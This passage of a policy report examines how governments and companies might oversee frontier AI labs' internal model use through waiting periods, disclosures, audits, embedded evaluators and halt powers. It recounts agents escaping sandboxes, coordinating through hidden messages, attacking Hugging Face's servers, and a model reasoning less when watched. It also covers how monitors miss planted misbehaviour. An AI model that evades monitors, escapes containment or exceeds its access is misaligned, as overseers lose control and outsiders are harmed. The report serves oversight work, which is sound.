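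AI Futures Project suggests counting research as safety work if the company publishes the results and nearly all the code. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would then pay for it and share the benefits with its competitors. The group developed this test for a related rule that would require companies to spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research, and it says the rule could be combined with the lag. The minimum would start at 5 per cent, small enough to do little harm if companies wasted it, and later rise to perhaps 25 per cent.

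This is clever, but researchers might avoid using the company's real training code in work they had to publish, which would make their results less relevant to the real systems. A company also shouldn't publish a study of how agents escape from a sandbox before it has repaired the sandbox. AI Futures Project would let outside auditors approve such exceptions, so someone would still have to judge the difficult cases.

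Deciding what counts as AI research is no easier. Lorica asks whether it includes using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline, or having an agent run experiments and pick the best results. Both would probably count under AI Futures Project's wording, because the ban also covers assistance. So would much of what OpenAI's researchers did with Codex. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to classify a model's activity "with some iteration". But if programmers use the same agent for the company's products and its training software, auditors would have to sort a very large number of small tasks.

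### When does a changed model have to wait again?

A fingerprint shows that a checkpoint has changed but not by how much. If every change restarts the wait, a developer that corrects a dangerous behavior in a model has to hold back the corrected version for 10 or 90 days while staff keep using the faulty one. If small changes are exempt, the developer can improve the model in many small steps without ever restarting the wait.

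A regulator could limit the total change since the last full wait, measured by the computing power spent on further training. The limit would have to be low, because Mythos Preview developed unwanted behaviors within days of reinforcement learning. An exemption for urgent safety corrections would help, provided the developer tested the corrected version and the auditor could see what had changed.

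A developer can also improve a model without changing its weights, and therefore its fingerprint, by giving it new tools, letting it reason for longer or having a hundred copies work together. The rule would therefore have to cover the whole system that staff use, including its tools and permissions.

A company could also use the waiting model to train an older, approved one. The new model would write practice problems and solutions as training data, and some of its ability would pass to the approved model without the new model leaving its test environment. An outside contractor could generate such data and sell it to the company. As part of its rule on computing power, AI Futures Project would forbid companies to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' data, and a waiting period would need similar restrictions.

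Anthropic's own version has another gap. It covers only models that advance the frontier, so a company could exempt its new model by deciding that it merely equals a competitor's. A rule that covered every checkpoint above a set level of ability would not leave that decision to the company.

### How much research speed would a wait cost?

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates how much a wait before internal use would delay artificial superintelligence (ASI), using AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI could speed up its own development. A 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days, and Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by 37. The delay is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. It is still more than twice as long as the wait, presumably because the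 wait applies to each new model.

Amodei argued in September that another year or two before the most dangerous abilities arrive could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting period would not buy that much time. The same numbers are reassuring for a company that worries about losing speed. Both readings depend on a forecast of how AI will automate research, which nobody can yet test. A wait that doesn't slow progress can still be worthwhile if testers find a serious fault before the model gets access to the training code.

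A wait before internal use would slow a company more if new models arrived more often. According to Hyperdimensional, new models used to arrive every six to nine months and now arrive every three or four, and automated research could cut that to one or two. If a company finished a new model every month, a 90-day wait would keep its staff about three models behind, while a 10-day wait would never keep them more than one behind. AI Futures Project considers this an advantage of its proposed lag, which would slow development most when development is fastest. By their own reasoning, people who don't expect AI to accelerate its own progress would lose little by accepting the lag.

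Competition makes it harder for a company to adopt even a short wait on its own. Freedom Bunker reports Amodei's view that the leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another and seldom lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months. If Chinese companies had no such rule, a nine-month lag in research tools would shrink a nine-month American lead but not eliminate it, because people and older models would keep working. AI Futures Project argues that slower American progress would also slow China, since Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy and steal.

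### Who decides that the model is ready?

Lorica is generally cautious about new regulation, but he thinks it is practical in principle to require an evaluation before a model helps develop its successor. He also considers short delays to complete safety tests a reasonable compromise. He asks who would set the criteria and who would decide whether a model is safe enough, and he is not sure a developer's own assessment would be enough.

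A fixed wait of, say, 10 days is easy to apply, but someone needs the power to extend it and a standard for doing so. If testers find on the ninth day that a model has tampered with another model's training data, a rule that requires only the wait still lets engineers start using the tampering model two days later.

When the developer sets that standard, outsiders may never see it. *openai has already ended an internal pause* objects that OpenAI has never published the standard it applies, so the public learns nothing even if the company follows its review process perfectly. The post asks companies to publish their criteria before they make a decision. Doing so would take little effort and would stop a developer from adjusting the standard to fit a model it already wants to use.

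Published criteria can still be easy to satisfy on paper. Mowshowitz argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies could game risk reports, and says Anthropic has already written one safety framework for California's law and another that it actually follows. Freedom Bunker reports a different objection from Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company. He says that Amodei doesn't address how to keep the officials in charge of such rules honest, and that large developers would end up writing rules to shut out smaller ones.

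An honest and independent judge might also lack the evidence to decide. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* reports that the model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't tell whether the model was safe. Another 80 days of the same tests might not have changed their answer. The criteria would therefore have to specify in advance what happens when the tests are inconclusive. For example, the model could be kept out of AI research until better tests exist.

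American drug law addresses part of this question. A company that wants to give a new drug to people for the first time sends the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its laboratory and animal results, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The company may begin the trial 30 days after the FDA receives the application, or sooner if the agency allows it, unless the FDA has blocked it with a "clinical hold". An ethics board must separately approve the trial.

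The FDA's grounds for a hold include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury to participants, and too little information to assess that risk. The second ground prevents a company from benefiting from uncertainty about its own product. An AI rule with the same ground would have given Astra's testers a reason to say no.

The 30-day period is for reviewing results that the company already has. In the LessWrong proposal, the developer runs the tests during the wait, so a 10-day period has to cover both testing and any review. A closer equivalent to the 30-day period would start the wait when the developer submits its completed results. Developers would then choose how long to test, and a reviewer would have a fixed time to object.

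Drugs are easier to review in another way, because the compound doesn't change while the FDA reads the file, whereas an AI developer may have saved several newer checkpoints by the time a review ends. Stix and colleagues examine new drugs but pay more attention to pathogens, chemicals and pesticides, which they consider more like AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread.

Approval in drug law also covers only a first, small trial. Researchers usually give a few people a low dose and watch them before raising the dose. A developer could similarly let 20 engineers use a new model on ordinary software, with every action logged and no access to training code, and apply again before using the model to help build its successor.

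## How could outsiders check what a developer does internally?

If a developer promised to let only 20 engineers use a new model and to log everything the model does, outsiders would have almost no way to check. Released models are much easier to study, because customers complain about their mistakes and researchers run their own tests on them. An Amazon researcher, for example, found the jailbreak in Fable 5 within days of its release. Customers and outside researchers have no access to a model that the developer uses only internally.

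Even a company attacked by an internal model may not be able to identify the model. The public learned who was behind the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face only when OpenAI disclosed its role. The table compares the main ways outsiders could learn more.

| Means | What outsiders learn | How soon | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | That a developer or a model exists | When training starts, if the law requires it then | The developer leaves a model off the list |
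| Periodic reports | What internal models can do, what staff use them for and which safeguards apply | Up to three months late | The developer omits a problem or doesn't know about it |
| Incident reports | What happened in one serious case | Days after the developer notices | Nobody notices, or the developer decides that the case doesn't qualify |
| Whistleblowers | What staff saw and managers did not pass on | At any time | Staff fear dismissal or don't recognise the danger |
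| Audits | Whether the developer followed its own rules | Often once a year | The auditor checks too little or wants to keep the client |
| Embedded evaluators | How training, testing and decisions work from day to day | Possibly the same day | The developer restricts their access or ignores their findings |

### Listing the models

New York's register will list developers but not their models. A more useful register would also list each frontier model when its training begins, with the planned computing power and the name of a responsible manager. This wouldn't describe the model's behaviour, but with such a list, an official could have asked OpenAI about Internal Model 1 in May 2026.

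Some developers may not have a complete list of their own internal models. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) expect most of the cost of reporting to come at the start, when a company has to build this inventory. They would include any model that does "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, whether or not the company has also released it to customers.

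This definition works less well for models that staff are still training or testing. In the ExploitGym runs, Internal Model 1 was the subject of the test, not a tool for carrying it out. OpenAI could have argued that those runs did not count as a privileged task, so a legal register should cover training and testing explicitly.

### What a report should contain

California and New York require developers to summarize the risks from internal use but let them decide most of what the summaries contain. Delaney and colleagues propose that each report be a safety case for using the model internally, with separate arguments about models that misbehave and insiders who misuse them. Each argument would cover means, motive and opportunity.

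To assess whether a model has the means to sabotage its successor's training, a developer could measure how many real tasks in the company's own code the model can complete. To assess motive, it could give the model a chance to act against the company while apparently unmonitored, and list any misbehaviour staff have seen in ordinary work. To assess opportunity, it could describe the model's permissions, how much of the code the model writes is used without a person reading it, and what fraction of known bad behaviours the monitors catch.

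Delaney and colleagues expect the argument that a model lacks the means to cause harm to weaken first, because models keep improving, and they think motive will matter most in the long run. Motive is hard to measure, though, because models sometimes act as if they share their developer's goals when they don't. The argument that a model lacks the opportunity is strongest when the developer regularly tests its own controls by attacking them. A developer should therefore provide evidence on means, motive and opportunity, in case one argument fails.

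The developer would have to argue that internal use adds little to the risk from AI systems the public can already use, not that the risk is zero. This comparison is practical, but the acceptable level of risk rises whenever somebody releases a more dangerous model. Charnock and colleagues raise a related concern, that a company could defend its weak governance by pointing to a competitor's.

Two of the proposed standards make it harder for a company to write a flattering report. The company would have to present the strongest arguments against its own conclusion and explain why it left out any recommended evidence. Without that explanation, a regulator can't tell whether a test was unnecessary or the company preferred not to run it.

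Charnock and colleagues take a simpler approach, with 15 questions about capabilities, usage, safeguards and governance. For companies that find this too much, they suggest starting with four:

- Which concerning behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
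- What proportion of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how?

The last question is especially useful because a regulator can compare the answers over time. But none of the four covers what the models have done wrong, even though the paper recognises that information about recent incidents would help outsiders. Delaney and colleagues ask for this information, with a threshold low enough that the report includes early warning signs as well as confirmed misalignment.

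The example entry below, for an invented model called Heron-3, combines the two proposals. The last column shows one possible division between public and confidential information.

| Item | Sample entry, first quarter of 2027 | Who would see it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Research model with no planned release, from the same family as the public Heron-2 | Regulator first, public after a delay |
| Difference from public models | Much better at finding software flaws, about equal in biology | Public, in outline |
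| Uses | Writing training code, generating practice tasks, checking test results | Public, in outline |
| Autonomy | Works for up to nine hours without human direction | Regulator |
| Human review | Staff read 700 of its 2,000 changes to the training code | Public |
| Monitoring | Monitors caught 46 of 50 planted cases of misbehaviour | Regulator |
| Observed misbehaviour | 14 attempts to reach blocked services; in three cases, agents left files for other agents | Regulator, with a public summary |
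| Access | 210 staff, including 12 with a helpful-only version | Regulator, in a confidential annex |
| Strongest counterargument | The monitors do not cover contractors' tests | Regulator |

From this entry, a regulator would learn that 1,300 changes to the training code went in without a person reading them. The monitors missed 8 per cent of the planted cases and may miss a larger share of real ones, because a model can misbehave in ways that nobody thought to test. The regulator should immediately ask about the files that agents left for each other, since the trouble at OpenAI began in much the same way.

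Both papers recommend a report at least roughly every three months, and sooner after an important change. Delaney and colleagues would allow 14 days for a full update after a serious, unforeseen incident. If OpenAI had treated what its internal team saw in late May as such an incident, the update would have been due by mid-June, about four weeks before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers. The people writing the update would have needed that team to tell them what it had seen.

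### Disclosing how AI builds new models

In October 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, proposed that developers disclose how they use AI to develop new models. At the time, a federal task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with developers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*).

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) sets out a detailed disclosure plan adapted from the rules for companies listed on American stock exchanges. Those companies file quarterly accounts and promptly report major events in between. Under the plan, a frontier developer would report to the federal government every quarter on how far AI had automated its research, and would file again within four business days of discovering a material change.

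The main figure would be the share of computing power that the company uses for autonomous AI work in each of several categories. ARI prefers this to the company's own estimate of how many researcher hours AI has replaced, because an examiner can check computing records. But the figure can understate an agent's influence, since an agent needs very little computing power to write one line of code that affects a whole training run.

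Developers would also have to report what share of the AI's output people examine, and whether that review amounts to meaningful oversight. Reviewers must be able to intervene before the output enters other work, have enough information to judge it, and receive it slowly enough to assess each action. In the Heron-3 example, staff read 35 per cent of the changes, but the company would probably still fail ARI's test if three engineers approved all 700 in one afternoon.

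The filings would be confidential, apart from public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, and a government report that combines data from all developers. ARI would penalise companies for knowingly false statements or missing records, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. This should encourage frankness, but it only partly answers Charnock and colleagues' worry that companies may avoid examining their own practices too closely if they have to disclose the results.

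These filings would mainly help the government notice hidden acceleration. They would probably have revealed little about the gaps in OpenAI's sandbox, because a company can run a badly isolated test even if it automates none of its research. ARI's plan therefore also includes prompt reports of safety incidents.

### When management doesn't know

A regulator may be unable to verify any of these reports. Charnock and colleagues accept that a developer could understate its risks if no outsider can check, but they think it has little incentive to mislead, because its published safety framework is a written record that others can later use against it. This may deter deliberate lies, but it doesn't prevent errors when the people writing a report don't know what happened. Incident reports have the same weakness, since the legal deadlines start only when the developer learns of an incident.

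Employees can tell outsiders what management has missed or kept quiet. At OpenAI, members of one team saw the agents' messages about six weeks before the attack. However, whistleblowers can report a danger only if they recognise it. The on-call staff who handled the 27 June alert decided the test could continue, so they may not have thought there was anything to report.

Fear of dismissal can also keep people quiet. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three employees in autumn 2026, and that two of them said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on handling sensitive information. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. Outsiders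 can't tell which account is right, but a dispute like this may discourage other employees from talking to evaluators either way.

The law may not protect employees who take concerns to outside evaluators. California's whistleblower protections don't mention these evaluators. Legislators could add approved evaluators to the list of people employees can safely go to with concerns. Congress could do this through a draft House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, which combines whistleblower protections with incident reports and independent audits, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

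### Audits

Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. An auditor could, for example, pick 20 security alerts from the past year and check whether staff followed the company's procedures for each. This might have uncovered the mishandled alert of 27 June, but only long after the attack. Annual audits are mostly useful for finding bad habits before they cause another incident.

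California's new register of auditors addresses the separate problem of finding someone qualified to do the work. In the Carnegie report *Trust but Verify*, Scott Singer and colleagues argue that government bodies should verify companies' claims about their safeguards, and that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating AI. The register may help, but an auditor can't do much if the developer's framework contains only vague promises.

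ARI therefore separates whether a company follows its published framework from whether the framework is good enough. Private auditors could eventually help check the first, but ARI would always leave the second to the government. It also wants examiners to test models, which can reveal dangers the company hasn't responded to, and to inspect records, which can reveal that the company skipped its tests.

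Federal audits are still voluntary. Under the White House accord of September 2026, leading AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see, which risks they investigate and what they can publish. Even so, having pledged publicly, a company may find it awkward to refuse an auditor altogether.

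Senate negotiators have discussed a stronger system that would let the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to a Senate aide and a lobbyist cited in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). If the final text referred only to products, it could leave out research models that nobody plans to sell.

Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they examine also pays them. Anthropic's draft federal bill would let developers pay evaluators directly as long as the fee doesn't depend on the findings, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. That condition would bar developers from paying more for favorable findings, but an evaluator on a fixed fee would still want the company to hire it again.

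ARI proposes a more thorough system, in which developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator, and the fund would pay the auditors. The regulator would cap the share of an auditor's income from any one developer, make auditors rotate, and restrict job moves between auditors and the companies they examine. The government would do all the examinations at first, because ARI sees no healthy market in private auditors yet. In the final phase, each developer would choose one auditor for each type of risk and the government would assign a second. A large difference between their findings would trigger a review, so a lenient auditor would risk being caught.

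Accounting has a similar arrangement. Listed American companies choose and pay their own auditors, but after the scandals at Enron and WorldCom, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the auditors' work. ARI uses this board as its model. Its private auditors would also lose their initial protection from lawsuits once the public came to depend mainly on them, giving them another reason to be careful.

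### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside the developer with continuing access to its models and records. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't learn this by testing the model alone.

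Apollo is becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the idea. But the events of July support it, and so does a small example of what such access can achieve. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company's staff had missed.

On 12 September 2026, Amodei pledged to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also works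 with SecureBio and is in early discussions with several organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce on 16 November. Mowshowitz considers all four good choices but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't give the assessors employee-level access. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention Altman's pledge. The agreements are only a first phase, so OpenAI may still widen access.

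Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies give their findings little weight. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims and report the results publicly. For example, if a developer claims that its monitors cover every test in which a model can use tools, the evaluator could compare the list of running tests with the monitoring records. In July, this check would have shown that nobody was monitoring the models' reasoning in ExploitGym.

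Narrow claims are easier to check, but a developer could choose ones that avoid its weakest points. Evaluators should therefore be able to add their own questions and say publicly what they could not examine. METR and Redwood's investigation of the July attack, for example, did not cover the training in which the agents' behaviour may have begun.

The number of evaluators matters too. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argues that six METR researchers cannot audit a frontier lab. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, so some things will go unreviewed. He is probably right about a full audit, but six people can still check a few important claims well. Readers should not mistake their report for a judgement on the whole company.

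Accenture's role raises the problem of payment again, because Anthropic funds its work directly. The two companies have also run a joint business group under a partnership since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture is large enough not to depend on one client, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. Anthropic is also discussing pilots in which non-profits would use their own money. That would remove the fee, but Anthropic would still decide how much access the non-profits get.

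### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They read logs, attend meetings and watch equipment tests. Federal rules require the operator to give them office space and the same immediate access to the plant as a regular employee, subject to security and safety checks. The operator's staff may not warn others that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to.

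The access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September has a close precedent in nuclear inspection, but nuclear inspectors work for the government and have their access by law. A plant's owner can't end the arrangement after a critical report or choose a friendlier inspector. Nuclear companies pay fees that cover much of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's costs, but the commission decides whom to send, and it moves inspectors after some years so that they don't become too close to the plant's staff.

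Even on-site inspectors can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining. The damage had developed over several years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant. There were warning signs, such as rust and acid deposits, but neither the operator nor the NRC understood how serious they were. Similarly, OpenAI staff saw the agents' messages without understanding what they meant.

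Inspecting a frontier AI developer would be harder in some respects than inspecting a nuclear plant. Nuclear plants change slowly and have detailed licences, so an inspector can compare a pump or a procedure with an approved description. A frontier developer may change its training tasks every day and run thousands of jobs at once. Its inspectors would need software access to current records of every job, and probably AI tools to search them. They would also need written standards, because otherwise an inspector who found an unmonitored test might have no rule to cite against it.

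### Secrets and scarce experts

Every evaluator with deep access is another insider who could leak a company's methods or help someone steal its weights. Developers can reduce this risk by letting evaluators inspect logs and query models without copying weights, since most of the checks above don't require a copy. Charnock and colleagues recommend publishing only outlines and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted evaluators through secure channels, as financial auditors do.

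They also warn that some figures could speed up competition. If a company revealed that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, rivals might feel they had to shift theirs too. Delaney and colleagues point out that a misbehaving AI system might also read a report. A detailed public description of the monitors could end up in the training data of the models they are meant to watch, which is a good reason to keep that part confidential.

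The shortage of experts will probably take longer to solve. METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Transluce, one of OpenAI's four assessors, supplied a contributor to the Carnegie report. Since working on that report, one contributor has joined Anthropic, an adviser has joined OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the California office that receives developers' confidential summaries. These overlaps show how small the field is, though they don't mean that anyone involved lacks independence. Strict limits on moving between developers and the organizations that check them would protect evaluators' independence but make the shortage worse.

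Paying for outside checks is part of the difficulty. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and asked who would pay for their work. A government that wants its own examiners has to compete for staff with some of the best-funded companies in the world. ARI suggests dedicated funding and hiring examiners under the special pay rules of a national laboratory.

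## Who should be able to halt training or internal use, and at what cost?

An outside evaluator who finds an unmonitored test can report it, but the test continues until someone with the authority to stop it does. In the United States, only the developer clearly has that authority over training and internal use. Developers and members of Congress have proposed giving some of it to a court or a federal agency, or sharing it through an agreement among companies.

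A halt can take several forms. If a developer pauses training, the model's weights stop changing, but staff can still use existing checkpoints. If it delays a release, customers have to wait, but work inside the company can continue unchanged. In both cases, the developer can keep running capability tests, like the one during which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

### Developers that stopped their own work

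On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing for deployment. It also kept its largest planned run on hold, and later said it had restarted that run on 28 August.

On 20 September, a research model escaped containment and contacted an outside chatbot. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. On 25 September, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering training, tests and tool use for its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October, but OpenAI will not resume training the escaped model and plans a fresh run instead.

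Anthropic suspended outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. On 30 November it announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January. Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

| Decision | What stopped | What could continue | Condition for resuming |
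|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning on models due for deployment; the largest planned run | Smaller runs | Review of the paused jobs and study of the smaller runs |
| OpenAI, September to 1 October | Training, tests and tool use for the most capable models | Work with less capable models | Proven fixes and further attacks on its own defences |
| OpenAI, late September | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal use, once the pause ended | Meeting the company's own safety criteria |
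| Anthropic, August | Outside hacking tests; high-risk training environments | Other training | Review of the environments by people |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of the next model | Training, testing and use of existing models | Enough progress on security and alignment, or a longer delay |
| Anthropic, from November | General release of new frontier models | Internal use, though Anthropic also delayed one model's full internal deployment | Better detection of misuse |

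Of the pauses in the table, only OpenAI's September pause would clearly have stopped the ExploitGym test, because it covered all testing of the company's most capable models. A delay in pretraining would not have stopped it. Internal Model 1's trouble began in reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining, and Anthropic can still do reinforcement learning on its existing models.

The delay frees up people and time for safety and security work. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 others to follow. The company has also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems. This work may well make the next model safer to train, and some of it also protects current models.

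A developer can act sooner than anyone else because it sees the alerts first. OpenAI could have stopped its tests at any time from May through July 2026, and it did stop them for three days in early July. It resumed them because the people in charge did not know about the agents' message board. In the failure on 20 September, by contrast, an employee had seen the alert, but the run still went on for hours. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, plans to push for an AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut down their systems. OpenAI thought it had such means, so a useful version of the law would also require companies to test them regularly.

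A company that stops also bears most of the cost, which gives it a reason to break a promise to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The November delay shows that Anthropic will sometimes stop without such a pledge. But Amodei presents the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments, and argues that self-regulation is not enough because one company that refuses to take part could endanger the public.

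### A judge, at the Commerce Department's request

In October 2026 Anthropic was privately showing members of Congress a draft bill under which a federal judge could overrule a developer and suspend its model. CNA describes the procedure, relying on a Politico report. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. If they found an "imminent enumerated risk", they would have to tell the department within 72 hours of completing the assessment. The department could then ask a federal judge in the District of Columbia for a suspension. No other department, agency or official could suspend the model's development, deployment or internal use.

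The government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The government could not block a model just because a company was secretly using it to get ahead of its rivals, however much power the company gained.

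Suppose the bill had been law and an evaluator at OpenAI had completed an assessment on 27 June, the day of the alert that staff traced to the message board. The Commerce Department would have had the evaluator's report by 30 June, 11 days before agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, which is probably enough time to find a judge. But the evaluator would have known only that agents were leaving each other messages and moving through the company's network, and could hardly have called this an imminent billion-dollar risk. Even the completed attack fell far short of that level. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that no incident the leading developers have disclosed has caused damage or deaths on that scale.

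The 72 hours also start only when the evaluator finishes the assessment. An evaluator who noticed something odd in late June, with an assessment due in September, would have had no deadline under this clause until September.

Anthropic's public proposals go further than this draft. In June 2026 it published a framework that would let a government agency block or withdraw models that pose an unacceptable risk, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Amodei's November essay would extend this power to training runs and internal use. An "unacceptable" risk could be well short of an imminent mass-casualty event, and neither proposal, as reported, requires a judge's involvement. Anthropic may have written the narrower draft because it thought Congress would pass it. It also has reason to want a judge involved, because in June it lost two models for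 almost three weeks to an export letter that no court had reviewed.

The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. This seems to conflict with the November essay, in which Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* also describes him as opposing broad preemption. If Congress passed the October version, California and New York could lose reports they now receive or will soon receive, while the federal government would gain a power it could rarely use.

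### An agency with its own power to stop work

Some American safety inspectors can stop dangerous work themselves, while others need a court order. If an Occupational Safety and Health Administration inspector finds factory workers in imminent danger, the inspector can warn them and urge the employer to act, but only a federal court can order the work to stop. A federal mine inspector can order everyone out of the dangerous area immediately, and the operator can contest the order afterwards.

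The mining rule suits AI agents better. OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face on 10 July and were running commands on its servers the next day, so even a fast court might have been too slow to stop them.

The FRONTIER Act, the House bill from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would create the power closest to the mine inspector's. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use by emergency order, as Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) explains. The Secretary would first have to find that the activity "presents an imminent catastrophic risk".

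This would save time, but the Secretary would have had the same difficulty in June as Anthropic's judge, because a message board does not look like an imminent catastrophe. The Secretary would also have needed to hear about it, and in June only OpenAI's staff knew. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan is reworking the bill to expand incident reporting, among other changes. Expanded reporting could help the Secretary learn of such incidents.

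A lower threshold might solve the first problem, if the order it allowed was short and narrow. For example, the law could let an agency stop a test for a few days whenever an agent had reached the internet without permission, and require a safety case before the work resumed. Officials could use network records to show that this had happened, and would not have to predict a disaster. OpenAI's agents had met that condition by 26 May.

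In September, Senate Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a different bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports that it would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The negotiators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they had published no text by mid-September.

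Neither the American AI Security Act nor a power to block releases could have stopped Internal Model 1, which OpenAI never planned to release. The duty of care might have done more, since a company that expects to defend its conduct in court has a reason to investigate alerts. However, OpenAI could have argued that the duty did not apply because a research model is not a product.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a much stronger bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on 23 September. Companies would need government authorisation to develop advanced models that meet certain criteria, and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. A new cabinet-level department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system. Some people who recklessly broke the law could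 face up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until the federal agency exists, according to Crowell & Moring.

That pause would have prevented the July attack if it had been in force in May and had covered Internal Model 1, because OpenAI could not have begun the reinforcement learning. It would also have stopped much harmless work. Once the department was running, prevention would have been less certain, because officials would have relied on OpenAI's application, which could not have included the fact that one of the company's spreadsheet tasks was impossible. They might have asked whether the package service that agents could use from their sandboxes was itself connected to the internet. A good answer could have prevented the attack with little disruption to other work.

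The bill permanently bans artificial superintelligence, so the ban's scope depends on how the bill defines the term. Crowell & Moring list several of the criteria, including the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all disclosed cases of models getting into other organisations' systems. If meeting one or two of the criteria were enough, the permanent ban could cover existing models. If a system had to meet all of them, a company might be able to keep training a very dangerous one.

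None of these bills was law at the start of December 2026. The Sanders and Casar bill was still in committee, and Anthropic's was a private draft. Any bill still pending in January will lapse. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, fewer than the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto by President Trump. Both parties have members who support rules for frontier models, but Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

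### Limits that companies or countries agree on

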